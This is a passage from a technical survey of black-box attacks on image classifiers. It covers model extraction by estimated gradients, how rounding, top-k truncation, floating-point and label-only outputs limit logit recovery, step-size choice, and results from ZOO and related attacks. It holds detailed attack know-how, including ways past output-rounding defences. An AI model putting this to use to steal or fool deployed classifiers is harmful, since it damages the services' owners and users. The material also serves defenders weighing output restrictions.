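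Their argument begins with the gradient of the divergence with respect to the image. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero, and what remains is

Σ_i [∇p_i log(p_i / q_i) − (p_i / q_i) ∇q_i]

When the student is close to the victim, p_i = q_i (1 + γ_i), where γ_i is a small relative error. The logarithm of 1 + γ_i is then approximately γ_i. Substituting this and using the zero sum again for the student's probabilities gives

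Σ_i γ_i (∇p_i − ∇q_i)

Truong and colleagues then use the softmax Jacobian to convert the gradients of probabilities into gradients of logits. The two models' Jacobians become equal as their probabilities do, and the Jacobian cannot make a vector longer, because all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. They conclude that the gradient of the divergence is no longer than

Σ_i γ_i (∇v_i − ∇s_i)

The gradient of the ℓ1 distance is

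Σ_i sign(v_i − s_i) (∇v_i − ∇s_i)

where the sign is 1 or −1. The same differences between gradients appear in both sums, but the divergence multiplies them by factors that shrink to zero as the student improves, while the ℓ1 distance multiplies them by 1 or −1.

A two-class example shows the effect. Suppose the victim's logits differ by 2, giving probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119, and the student's differ by 1.9. As the student's difference widens, the divergence initially falls at a rate of 0.011 per unit of logit difference, but at a difference of 1.99 the rate is only 0.001. The ℓ1 distance between the centred logits falls at a rate of 1 in both cases. It keeps this slope until the logits match exactly, where it has no derivative. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this but found that it did no harm in practice.

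They call the claim a hypothesis and write that it does not seem possible to prove it rigorously without further assumptions about the data or how the student converges. One gap is that the terms in the ℓ1 sum could cancel. Another is that a student that imitates the victim well may also respond to changes in the image as the victim does, which would shrink the differences ∇v_i − ∇s_i and, with them, the gradient of the ℓ1 distance.

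The step with the Jacobian is also too loose, because the Jacobian mixes the classes and its eigenvalues therefore do not justify the bound on the whole sum. Carrying out the multiplication gives p_i − q_i as the factor in front of ∇v_i − ∇s_i. This factor still shrinks to zero as the student improves, so the comparison with the ℓ1 distance still holds.

Measurements by Truong and colleagues support a weaker version of the claim. As the student's accuracy approached the victim's, the gradient of the divergence became much smaller. The gradient of the ℓ1 distance also shrank, but more slowly and by less. An attack can still succeed with a shrinking gradient, since Kariyappa and colleagues report accurate copies using the divergence.

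### From the image to the generator

To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the generator's weights θ, of which there are often millions. Estimating a derivative for each weight by finite differences would take millions of queries. Kariyappa and colleagues instead split the gradient with the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

Here L is the disagreement. The factor ∂L/∂x is its gradient with respect to the image, which the attacker estimates from queries. This gradient has only 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 victim. The factor ∂x/∂θ describes how the image changes with the generator's weights. Because the attacker owns the generator, they can compute the product by ordinary backpropagation, starting from the estimated image gradient.

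Errors in the estimated image gradient carry over to the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The chain rule is linear in the image gradient, so an estimate that is right on average for the image is also right on average for the weights. The attacker updates the generator with batches of 128 or 256 images, each with its own random directions, so some of the error averages out within a batch and more over many updates. This helps explain why very poor estimates for individual images can still train a generator.

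Adding ε u to an image may push some colour values outside the range that the victim accepts. The generators in both attacks end with the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Both attacks add the random step just before this function, so the altered image stays valid. The estimate is then a gradient with respect to the function's inputs, and backpropagation starts from them.

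Each generator update uses m + 1 queries per image, where m is the number of random directions, and each student update uses one. Truong and colleagues update the student five times for every generator update. With one direction, 71% of the queries go to training the student, but with ten directions only 31% do. Using more directions makes the gradient estimates more accurate but leaves fewer queries for training the student.

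### Small probabilities magnify errors

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, showing how strongly each pixel influenced it. When the explanation is the gradient of a class's probability, an attacker doesn't need to estimate the gradient. The attack by Miura and colleagues uses such gradients directly. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, a 2026 survey, describes their proof that, under their formulation, this gives the same generator update as white-box access.

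The explanation concerns probabilities, though, and the attack needs gradients of logits. Miura and colleagues convert them by differentiating the centred logarithms, which for K classes gives

∇z*_i = ∇p_i / p_i − (1/K) Σ_j ∇p_j / p_j

The corresponding term in their paper does not match this derivative, which follows directly from the definition of centring.

The factors 1/p_i are necessary because the gradient of a small probability is itself small, but they also magnify any error in that gradient. If a class has a probability of 0.000001, an error of 0.000001 in one entry of its gradient becomes an error of 1 after the division. Subtracting the average over the classes then spreads the error to the other classes. With ten classes, the unlikely class ends up with an error of 0.9 and each of the others with an error of −0.1, even if their own gradients had no error. If the service reports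 a probability of zero, the formula is undefined for every class.

Finite differences of centred log-probabilities have the same weakness, because a small error in p_i changes log p_i by roughly the error divided by p_i. The ℓ1 distance uses every class, so it includes the errors of the least likely ones. A margin loss uses only two classes, so errors in the others don't affect it, but in a targeted attack one of the two is the target, which may start with a very small probability.

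## What rounding, truncation and finite precision remove

A service that rounds its output adds an error to every probability. If the rounding unit is q, the printed probability lies within q/2 of the true value p, so its logarithm can be off by about

q / (2p)

When probabilities are rounded to three decimals, the rounding step q is 0.001. The log-probability of a class with p = 0.5 is then off by at most 0.001, but for a class with p = 0.005 the error can reach 0.1.

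The formula is accurate only when p is much larger than q. For the smallest printed values, it is better to use the range of possible true probabilities. A printed 0.001 can represent any probability from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and the logarithms of these limits differ by 1.10. The difference is 0.51 for a printed 0.002, 0.10 for 0.010 and 0.01 for 0.100.

### Rounding the four-class example

The earlier example had four classes with logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Rounding its probabilities to three decimals and then recovering the logits gives:

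| True logit | True probability | Printed probability | Error in log-probability | Recovered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.864955 | 0.865 | 0.0001 | 3.015 |
| 1 | 0.117059 | 0.117 | −0.0005 | 1.015 |
| −1 | 0.015842 | 0.016 | 0.0099 | −0.975 |
| −3 | 0.002144 | 0.002 | −0.0695 | −3.055 |

The top class has almost no error before centring, but its recovered logit is 0.015 too high because centring spreads each class's error to the others. Here the least likely class accounts for most of the error in the top two classes.

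The recovered logits are off by 0.027 on average. Truong and colleagues measured errors of around 0.00001 on their victim models, so three-decimal output would make their errors more than a thousand times larger if those models' probabilities resembled these. The error in a margin loss is much smaller when both of its classes are likely. The difference between the top two logits comes out as 2.0006 instead of 2, while the difference between the top and bottom logits comes out as 6.07 instead of 6.

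### Zeros and floors

Rounded to two decimals, the probabilities become 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.00. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the standard for computer arithmetic recommends returning minus infinity (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019, *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*). The mean of the log-probabilities is then minus infinity, so one zero makes the centred logits of all four classes unusable. A margin loss can still be computed unless one of its two classes has a rounded probability of zero.

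In a targeted attack, that class is often the target. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* describes networks that gave one class a probability of 1.0 and the rest 0 or nearly 0, which made the attack's initial loss infinite. The attackers added a small amount to every probability to keep the logarithm finite. Another option is to replace only the zeros with a small number, called a floor.

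Either remedy makes the calculation possible, but the attacker has to invent the missing value. With different floors, the two-decimal example gives:

| Floor | Recovered logits (true values 3, 1, −1, −3) |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.72, 0.75, −1.04, −2.43 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.85, 2.88, 1.09, −8.82 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.15, 5.18, 3.39, −15.72 |

The differences between the recovered logits of the first three classes are the same in every row, but the logits themselves depend on the floor. If n of the K classes have a reported probability of zero, making the floor ten times smaller raises the recovered logit of every other class by 2.30 × n/K. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, 990 of them reported as zero, the increase is 2.28, and the recovered logits depend more on the attacker's choice of floor than on the victim model.

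Half the rounding unit, here 0.005, is the largest probability that could have been rounded to zero. Using it as the floor gives the best result in the table, but a class with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ would need a far smaller floor. Adding a constant to every probability also distorts the small probabilities that the service did report. For example, adding 0.001 to the exact probability 0.002144 raises its logarithm from −6.15 to −5.76.

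A floor also affects gradient estimates. As long as the class's probability rounds to zero, its floored log-probability stays constant, so the estimated slope is zero. When the true probability passes 0.005, the printed value jumps to 0.01. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, the log-probability then jumps by 9.2, which over a step of 0.01 gives a slope of about 920. With a floor of 0.005, it jumps by only 0.69.

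An attacker copying a model can avoid floors by leaving classes reported as zero out of the mean and the loss. Centring only the first three classes gives 1.91, −0.06 and −1.85, where exact probabilities would give 2, 0 and −2. The attacker then has to centre the student's logits over the same three classes. The student learns nothing about the fourth class from that image, except that its probability is below 0.005.

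### Steps too small to register

A finite difference compares two outputs, and if the step is small, both may round to the same number. Suppose that raising one colour value increases the log-probability of the second class at a rate of 1. A step of 0.001 raises that class's probability from 0.117059 to 0.117176. Both round to 0.117 at three decimals, so the estimated slope is 0. The rounded value changes to 0.118 only when the step reaches about 0.0038, and the estimate then jumps to 2.3.

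More generally, if the true probabilities fall at random between the printable values, a change smaller than the rounding unit q shows up in a fraction of cases equal to the change divided by q, and then it appears as a full unit. With a step of 0.001 in this example, the attacker would measure a slope of about 8.5 in 12% of cases and 0 in the rest. These estimates average to the correct slope, but the attacker has to average over different images or directions, because repeating the same query returns the same rounded number.

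Moré and Wild (2010), in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, show the same failure without a classifier. Their test program computes t² by taking 30 successive square roots of t, squaring the result 30 times to get back to t, and then squaring once more. The accumulated rounding errors are around 5 × 10⁻⁷. With a step of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, a common default for finite differences, the program returns the same value at both points, so the estimated derivative is 0. With a well-chosen step, the estimate is correct to about four digits.

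Random directions are especially prone to this problem because most are nearly at right angles to the gradient. In d dimensions, a random step of length ε changes a function by about ε/√d times the length of its gradient. Truong and colleagues used steps of 0.001. If the gradient of the second class's log-probability had a length of 10, such a step on an image with 3,072 colour values would change the probability by about 0.00002. Three-decimal output would change only about 2% of the time.

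In data-free model extraction, the gradient estimate does not become zero when the victim's output stays the same. The attacker sees the student's output at full precision, so the measured disagreement between the two models still changes as the student's output changes. The attacker is then estimating the gradient of the disagreement with the victim's output held constant, which they could have computed by backpropagation through the student, without the extra queries.

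### The best step size

A larger step makes the rounding error less important but increases the error from curvature. The best step balances the two. Let g be the log-probability of one class as a function of one colour value, and let M be an upper limit on the size of its second derivative. Taylor's theorem gives

g(x + ε) = g(x) + ε g′(x) + ½ ε² g″(ξ)

for some point ξ between x and x + ε. If each log-probability has an error of at most η, the two errors together can change the difference g(x + ε) − g(x) by up to 2η. After division by ε, the error of the one-sided estimate is at most

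εM/2 + 2η/ε

The first term grows with the step ε and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to ε, M/2 − 2η/ε², equals zero. The best step is therefore 2√(η/M), where the error is at most 2√(ηM). Moré and Wild take the bound and the step from earlier work on rounding errors. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the corresponding result for whole gradients.

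For a class with p = 0.117 and three decimals, η is 0.0005/0.117, or about 0.0043. With M = 1, the best step and the error bound at that step are both about 0.13. At six decimals, both are about 0.004. Rounding a thousand times more finely reduces the error bound only about 32 times, because the bound is proportional to the square root of η. The table gives the best step for two of the classes in the example, which is also the error bound because M = 1.

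| Decimals | p = 0.117 | p = 0.0021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | reads 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.0041 | 0.031 |

If the true slope is 1, an error of 0.13 is tolerable, but an error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the slope itself. The step of 0.001 that Truong and colleagues used would be a poor choice for three-decimal output, because the error bound at p = 0.117 would be about 8.5. With six decimals, the bound would be 0.009, around twice the minimum.

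These are worst cases, in which the two rounding errors have their full size and opposite signs. Moré and Wild also analyse errors that behave like independent random numbers. If such errors are spread evenly between −η and η, the typical error for p = 0.117 at three decimals is about 0.06, with a step of about 0.08. Treating the two errors as independent is reasonable, even though rounding is not random, because a step of this size moves the probability across several rounding units. Moré and Wild found that their method also worked well on deterministic programs.

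Two-sided differences are less sensitive to rounding. If M is now a limit on the third derivative, the error is at most Mε²/6 + η/ε, and the best step is the cube root of 3η/M. In the three-decimal example, the step is 0.23 and the error is 0.027, about five times smaller than the one-sided error. Moré and Wild do not consider the improvement significant for noisy functions, because it requires an extra function evaluation. An attacker who receives three-decimal output may well find a fifth of the error worth nearly twice the queries.

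The errors add up over a full gradient. If every one-sided difference uses the best step, the bound of Berahas and colleagues on the length of the total error is √d times the error for one colour value. For a CIFAR-10 image this is about 7.2 at three decimals and 0.23 at six, again with p = 0.117 and M = 1. When the true gradient is shorter than this bound, the estimate is not guaranteed to point in a useful direction. Gradients often shrink as an optimisation nears its goal, so rounding can make an attack stall later even if it doesn't prevent the attack from starting.

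For random directions of length 1, Berahas and colleagues recommend a step of √(dη/M). When d is 3,072, this is 28 times as long as the step for single colour values. In the example it is 3.6, but it is spread over the whole image, so each colour value changes by only about 0.065. Even with this longer step, the gradient has to be about 110 times as long as with the coordinate-wise method to guarantee the same relative accuracy. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no advantage when the aim is an accurate gradient. Data-free extraction can work with much less accurate gradients, so their conclusion doesn't rule it out.

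### Finding the step without knowing the curvature

The attacker can read q from the number of decimals and so calculate η for each class, but has to estimate M. A rough estimate is enough because, according to Moré and Wild, misjudging the ratio of noise to curvature by a factor of 100 makes the error only about ten times larger. They estimate the curvature from the function's values at x − ε, x and x + ε, and accept the estimate if the second difference is at least 100 times the noise level and the three values are within about 10% of each other. This usually takes two to four evaluations. If in doubt, they prefer a step that is too long, since the error then varies less from one estimate to the next.

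Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021) use a bisection search to find a step that balances the two sources of error, without estimating the curvature. The method requires the noise level, which the attacker has. In *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations*, Shi, Xuan and colleagues (2021) compared finite differences with three established solvers. They concluded that optimisation researchers, who had largely dismissed finite differences as impractical for noisy functions, need to re-examine that view. They chose their steps using the noise level and a bound on the second or third derivative.

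An attacker who uses a margin loss can often take longer steps than one who uses a single log-probability, which reduces the effect of rounding. Part of the curvature of a log-probability comes from the additive constant, which a margin loss and mean-centred logits don't contain. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear up to the logits, so the difference between two logits changes linearly along a step until the step crosses into another linear piece.

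### Top-k truncation

Truncation removes some of the probabilities and leaves the rest exact. If a service returns only the top two classes of the example, the attacker receives 0.864955 and 0.117059. The difference between their logarithms is still exactly 2, but the attacker can no longer centre the values because that requires the mean over all four classes.

The two withheld probabilities add up to 1 − 0.982014 = 0.017986. The larger is therefore between 0.008993 and 0.017986, so its logit is between 3.87 and 4.57 below the top one, where the true gap is 4. The smaller is between 0 and 0.008993, so its logit is at least 4.57 below the top one, with no lower limit, where the true gap is 6.

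The missing total also sets an upper limit on the mean, because the logarithms of the two withheld probabilities have their highest sum when the probabilities are equal. Splitting the missing total evenly gives recovered logits of 2.78, 0.78, −1.78 and −1.78. The true centred logits of the top two classes are therefore at least 2.78 and 0.78, but they could be arbitrarily high if one withheld class had a probability close to zero.

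An attacker who wants to copy the model can again centre both models' logits over only the reported classes, which gives exactly 1 and −1 for the victim's top two. But the reported classes may change between an image and its altered copy, and a finite difference then compares logits centred over different sets of classes.

For fooling a classifier, truncation often removes less than it seems to. An untargeted attack can use the margin between the top two classes, so two exact probabilities are enough. Even the top probability alone gives

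log(p_1 / (1 − p_1)) = z_1 − log Σ_{j≠1} exp(z_j)

The last term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Blanchard and colleagues show that such a term is at least the largest logit in the sum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of terms. The result is a smoothed version of the margin between the top class and its strongest rival. In the example, the smoothed margin is 1.86 and the true margin is 2. An attacker can lower the smoothed margin using finite differences, as with any other loss.

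A targeted attack is harder because the target class usually starts outside the top k, so its log-probability is unknown and small steps don't show whether it is rising. Bounds based on the missing probability also require scores that add up to 1, and Google Cloud Vision's scores did not.

If a service returns only the top classes and also rounds their probabilities, the total probability of the omitted classes is uncertain. For example, if the top two probabilities are reported to three decimals as 0.865 and 0.117, the omitted classes total 0.018, with an error of up to 0.001. If the top probability rounds to 1.000, the smoothed margin computed from it is infinite.

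### Floating-point output

Storing a probability as a floating-point number rounds it, even if the service does not. A standard 32-bit floating-point number stores about seven significant digits and an exponent, so its rounding error is proportional to the number. Blanchard and colleagues give the largest relative error as 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. The logarithm of a stored probability is therefore off by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, whether the probability is 0.5 or 10⁻³⁰.

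The top probability can still round to exactly 1. To avoid overflow, programs usually subtract the largest logit, z_1, before taking exponentials, which makes the top probability 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of exp(z_j − z_1) over the other classes. Once s falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the computer rounds 1 + s to 1. If one other class accounts for nearly all of s, this happens when the top logit leads that class's logit by about 17. The small probabilities keep their precision down to about 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a lead of 87.

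The panda photograph from earlier has logits of 20, 2 and −1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the panda's probability is exactly 1, while the gibbon's is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the sloth's about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The log-probabilities are 0, −18 and −21, and centring them gives 13, −5 and −8, which are the true logits minus their mean of 7, apart from tiny errors. Small changes in the picture no longer alter the panda's probability, but they still alter the other two. A service that printed six decimals would return 1.000000, 0.000000 and 0.000000, from which an attacker could recover neither the centred logits nor the effects of those small changes.

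The table compares several formats for two classes. The figures for the number formats follow from the limits that Blanchard and colleagues list.

| Format | Lead at which the top class reads 1 | Lead at which the other class reads 0 | Largest error in log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | about 37 | about 745 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit | about 17 | about 104 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 16-bit (fp16) | about 8 | about 17 | 0.0005, more below p = 0.00006 |
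| 16-bit (bfloat16) | about 6 | about 87 | 0.004 |
| Six decimals | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0.0000005/p |
| Three decimals | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.0005/p |

Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places loses more information than 32-bit floating-point output because the spacing between printable values stays the same however small the probability is. The top class's probability rounds to 1 at the same point where its rival's rounds to 0, and the difference between their logits can then no longer be recovered. A service that instead printed only three significant digits, such as 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, would keep every log-probability accurate to within 0.005.

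Floating-point arithmetic also limits gradient estimates, though much less. With η at 6 × 10⁻⁸ and M = 1, the best one-sided step is about 0.0005, close to the step Truong and colleagues used. The true limit is somewhat higher because the softmax calculation adds its own errors. Blanchard and colleagues bound its relative error at about (K + 3) times the basic rounding error for K classes, or 8 × 10⁻⁷ for ten classes. The layers before the softmax add further errors.

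The owner of a network can avoid zeros altogether. *TwinTURBO* (2025) gives the usual method, which calculates the log-probability directly from the logits as

log p_i = z_i − max(z) − log Σ_j exp(z_j − max(z))

Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids taking the logarithm of a probability that has been rounded to zero, but an attacker can't do this without the logits. The zeros in the attack on distilled networks probably came from such rounding. If those networks returned ordinary 32-bit numbers, a target probability of exactly zero means that the top logit was about 100 above the target logit.

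### Labels alone

If a service returns only a label, the attacker learns from one query that the logit of that class is at least as high as every other. In the four-class example, logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3 produce the same label as 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, or as 50, −20, 49 and 7. The attacker therefore cannot recover any logit, or even the difference between two. Finite differences are also useless almost everywhere, because a small step rarely changes the label.

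With many queries, the attacker can find an image where the label changes from one class to another, which means the two classes' logits are equal there. By tracing the boundary around that image, the attacker can also work out the direction of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The gradient's length can't be recovered this way, because doubling all the logits would double it without changing any label.

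Copying a model with finite differences therefore works poorly when the victim returns only labels, as *CaBaGe* (2024) notes of the method of Truong and colleagues. *MisGUIDE* names two data-free attacks designed for label-only access, DisGUIDE and DFMS. According to *CaBaGe*, DFMS trains its generator to produce images that the student spreads across many classes. The attacker can compute the gradient of this objective by backpropagating through the student, so the generator can learn without the victim's logits.

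## Experiments on adversarial examples

Several research groups tested these methods on victim models that returned every class probability at full floating-point precision. Their experiments show how well estimated gradients can replace true ones and, to a lesser extent, how much taking the logarithm of the probabilities contributes.

### ZOO and the white-box attack it imitates

Chen and colleagues built ZOO as a black-box version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. ZOO computes its margin loss from log-probabilities, but the result equals the original loss, so the attacks differ mainly in how they obtain the gradient. ZOO estimates it using two-sided finite differences with a step of 0.0001, and updates 128 colour values per iteration, which takes 256 queries.

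The attacked models included the networks that Carlini and Wagner had used for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The untargeted tests used 200 images, and the targeted tests used 100 images with each of the nine wrong classes as the target. A third model was Inception-v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In the table, distortion is the average length of the change to the image.

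| Victim and aim | White-box success | ZOO success | White-box distortion | ZOO distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 0.380 | 0.399 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 100% | 88.9% | 0.373 | 1.199 |

On the small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack, but it used many queries. A full run takes 768,000 queries on MNIST (3,000 iterations) and 256,000 on CIFAR-10 (1,000 iterations). The attack could repeat the run up to nine times to find the best balance between distortion and margin loss, although it stopped a run early when the loss no longer fell. Bhagoji and colleagues report about 1.5 million queries per image for MNIST and 510,000 for CIFAR-10, or two full runs each. In their supplement, they report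 770,000 for MNIST, or one full run.

To attack Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues optimised a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the photograph, which left 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. With a limit of 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs. The distortion was about three times that of the white-box attack, but they expected more iterations to raise the success rate and reduce the distortion.

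They ran only one targeted attack on this network, on a photograph of a bagel that had resisted the untargeted attack. Inception-v3 gave "bagel" a probability of 97% and the target, "grand piano", 0.0006%, so their log-probabilities differed by about 12. Doubling the piano's probability reduces this difference by 0.69, but reduces the difference between the probabilities by only about 0.000006. The attack started with the small pattern, enlarged it twice, and first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it failed.

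Chen and colleagues establish that finite differences can replace backpropagation when the attacker uses log-probabilities. The bagel example shows why they considered the logarithm essential, but they report no run without it, so their results don't show how much worse the attack would do with plain probabilities.

### Cross-entropy or logit differences

Bhagoji and colleagues come closer to that measurement because they ran the same attack, the fast gradient sign method, with two losses. This attack uses only the sign of each derivative. Its single-step version moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The iterative version takes smaller steps, re-estimates the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change to any pixel value within ε.

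For MNIST, ε was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the iterative attack took 40 steps. For CIFAR-10, ε was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack took 10 steps. The two losses were the cross-entropy, whose gradient was estimated from the probability of a single class, and the difference between two recovered logits.

The next table shows success rates for one victim model per dataset, with the average distortion in brackets. The white-box columns come from *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work. CIFAR-10 distortions are on the 0 to 255 scale.

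| Attack | Cross-entropy, estimated gradient | Logit difference, estimated gradient | Cross-entropy, white-box | Logit difference, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted, single-step | 51.6% (3.3) | 92.9% (6.1) | 69.2% (5.9) | 90.1% (5.9) |
| MNIST, untargeted, iterative | 75.0% (3.6) | 100% (2.1) | 99.5% (4.4) | 100% (2.1) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, single-step | 49.1% (217) | 86.0% (410) | 82.6% (440) | 86.8% (438) |
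| CIFAR-10, untargeted, iterative | 62.0% (150) | 100% (66) | 100% (247) | 100% (66) |
| MNIST, targeted, single-step | 30.0% (6.0) | 29.9% (6.1) | 30.1% (6.1) | 30.1% (6.1) |
| MNIST, targeted, iterative | 100% (4.2) | 99.7% (2.7) | 100% (4.7) | 99.6% (2.7) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, single-step | 23.8% (440) | 23.0% (437) | 23.7% (440) | 23.5% (436) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, iterative | 100% (111) | 100% (90) | 100% (200) | 100% (90) |

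In the untargeted attacks with estimated gradients, the logit difference outperformed the cross-entropy by 25 to 41 percentage points. Most of that advantage disappears when the attacker has the true gradient. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrinks from 37 points to 4 in the single-step attack and from 38 points to none in the iterative attack. The cross-entropy is therefore a reasonable objective on CIFAR-10, but its gradient is hard to estimate from queries. The MNIST results are less clear, since a gap of 21 points remains in the single-step attack with the true gradient.

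The 2017 version also explains that the difficulty arose because changing a single pixel often left the correct class's probability exactly the same, even though the cross-entropy attack used a much larger finite-difference step than the logit attack (1.0 instead of 0.01). The distortions support this explanation. Moving all 3,072 colour values by 8 gives a change of length 443, but the single-step cross-entropy attack averaged only 217. It must have left about half or more of the values unchanged, which happens when the estimated derivative is zero.

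The number of images used in the iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The 2017 version gives 100 and the 2018 version 1,000, but both tables report the same success rates, all whole percentages, which suggests 100. Even with 100 images, chance could not plausibly explain a difference between 62% and 100%.

### What else differed between the two losses

The logarithm may not explain the whole gain, because the two attacks also used different classes. In the untargeted setting, the cross-entropy depends only on the correct class, while the logit difference also includes the most probable incorrect class. When the correct class's probability saturates at 1, taking its logarithm doesn't help, but floating-point output still records changes in the incorrect class's probability.

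The logarithm also matters less in this attack than in most others. Because it is an increasing function, the finite difference of one class's probability always has the same sign as that of its log-probability, and dividing by the probability doesn't change that sign. An attack that uses only signs therefore makes the same moves with a single class's probability as with its logarithm, provided the finite-difference step is the same.

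The targeted results fit this explanation. In targeted attacks, the cross-entropy depends on the target's probability, which usually starts small enough for floating-point output to record it precisely. The two losses succeeded about equally often in these attacks. The untargeted comparison therefore mainly demonstrates the value of including the rival class. The logarithm matters more when an attack uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, or weighs changes in two classes against each other. An experiment with the plain difference between two probabilities would have separated the effect of the rival class from that of the logarithm, but Bhagoji and colleagues report none.

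The lower distortion of the iterative logit attacks probably has a different cause. With κ = 0, the margin loss becomes flat as soon as the attack succeeds, so the image stops changing, while the cross-entropy loss keeps moving it further from the original. This would explain why the distortions differ just as much with white-box gradients.

The advantage of the logit difference also depended on how the victim was trained. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked models trained on adversarial examples. On an MNIST model trained with single-step examples, the iterative attack succeeded on 36.4% of images with the cross-entropy and 76.5% with the logit difference. On an MNIST model trained with iterative examples, the rates were 14.5% and 11.6%, and on a CIFAR-10 model trained the same way, they were 55.0% and 54.6%. One possible reason is that training on strong adversarial examples makes a model less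 confident, so its top probability is less often saturated.

### Using fewer queries

The iterative attack takes more than 60,000 queries per image because it estimates the full gradient at every step. Bhagoji and colleagues tried two ways to reduce that number. In random grouping, the attacker changes eight randomly chosen pixel values together and assigns the average derivative to all eight. The other method measures slopes only along principal components, the directions in which a set of similar images varies most, so the attacker needs such a set. All results below use logit differences.

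| Victim and attack | Method | Queries | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single-step | Every pixel value | 1,568 | 92.9% (6.1) | 29.9% (6.1) |
| | Groups of 8 | 196 | 61.5% (6.0) | 15.9% (5.9) |
| | 100 components | 200 | 88.1% (6.0) | 23.2% (5.9) |
| MNIST, iterative | Every pixel value | 62,720 | 100% (2.1) | 99.7% (2.7) |
| | Groups of 8 | about 8,000 | 98.4% (1.9) | 73.8% (2.5) |
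| | 100 components | 8,000 | 99.9% (2.5) | 96.2% (3.3) |
| CIFAR-10, single-step | Every colour value | 6,144 | 86.0% (410) | 23.0% (437) |
| | Groups of 8 | 768 | 66.8% (403) | 19.0% (438) |
| | 400 components | 800 | 66.9% (411) | 21.0% (438) |
| CIFAR-10, iterative | Every colour value | 61,440 | 100% (66) | 100% (90) |
| | Groups of 8 | 7,680 | 99.0% (81) | 97.0% (126) |
| | 400 components | 8,000 | 98.0% (141) | 81.0% (223) |

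Random groups made the single-step attacks much less successful but had little effect on most of the iterative ones, probably because iterative attacks estimate the gradient again at every step, so one bad estimate matters less. With about the same number of queries, random directions succeeded on 96.7% of MNIST images and 88.0% of CIFAR-10 images in untargeted attacks. These rates were somewhat lower than with random groups, but the distortion on CIFAR-10 was only about half as large.

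### Sensitivity to the step

Hayes's comparison of step sizes used 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels and targeted the least likely class. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05, and an attack failed if it needed a million queries or more. The table shows the results for random directions in which every entry is 1 or −1.

| Step | Two-sided success | Two-sided median queries | One-sided success | One-sided median queries |
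|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 17,442 | 91.59% | 23,816 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

A hundredfold change in the step had only a moderate effect on the number of queries the two-sided attack took. At the smallest step, the one-sided attack took about half as many queries as the two-sided attack, roughly as expected if the two estimates were equally accurate. Changing the distribution of the random directions altered the two-sided attack's median number of queries by less than 10% at any given step.

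Hayes assumed that the attacker could read the logits directly, so these results test gradient estimation but not logit recovery. In all three sets of experiments, the victims were research models and the attackers received their output at full precision. The small steps of 0.0001 depended on that precision. The experiments cannot show how many decimals an attack requires, or whether it would remain practical against a service that charges for queries or blocks suspicious customers.

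### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are several years old, and attacks that use a model's scores (probabilities or logits) have since split into several families. Many no longer estimate a gradient. The main alternative is random search, in which the attacker keeps a random change to the image if it lowers the score of the correct class (*Random Logit Scaling*, 2026). One such attack, SimBA, picks a random direction from a fixed set and either adds it to the image or subtracts it (*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, 2026).

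Random search only compares scores, which makes logit recovery less important. If the score depends on only one class, the probability and its logarithm lead to the same decisions. They can lead to different decisions if the score is the margin between two classes. Suppose the correct class and its rival have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 in one candidate image, and 0.80 and 0.04 in another. An attacker who minimises the difference between probabilities would keep the second image, where it is 0.76 instead of 0.85. An attacker who minimises the difference between log-probabilities would keep the first, where it is 2.89 instead of 3.00. Both margins still reach zero when the two classes tie.

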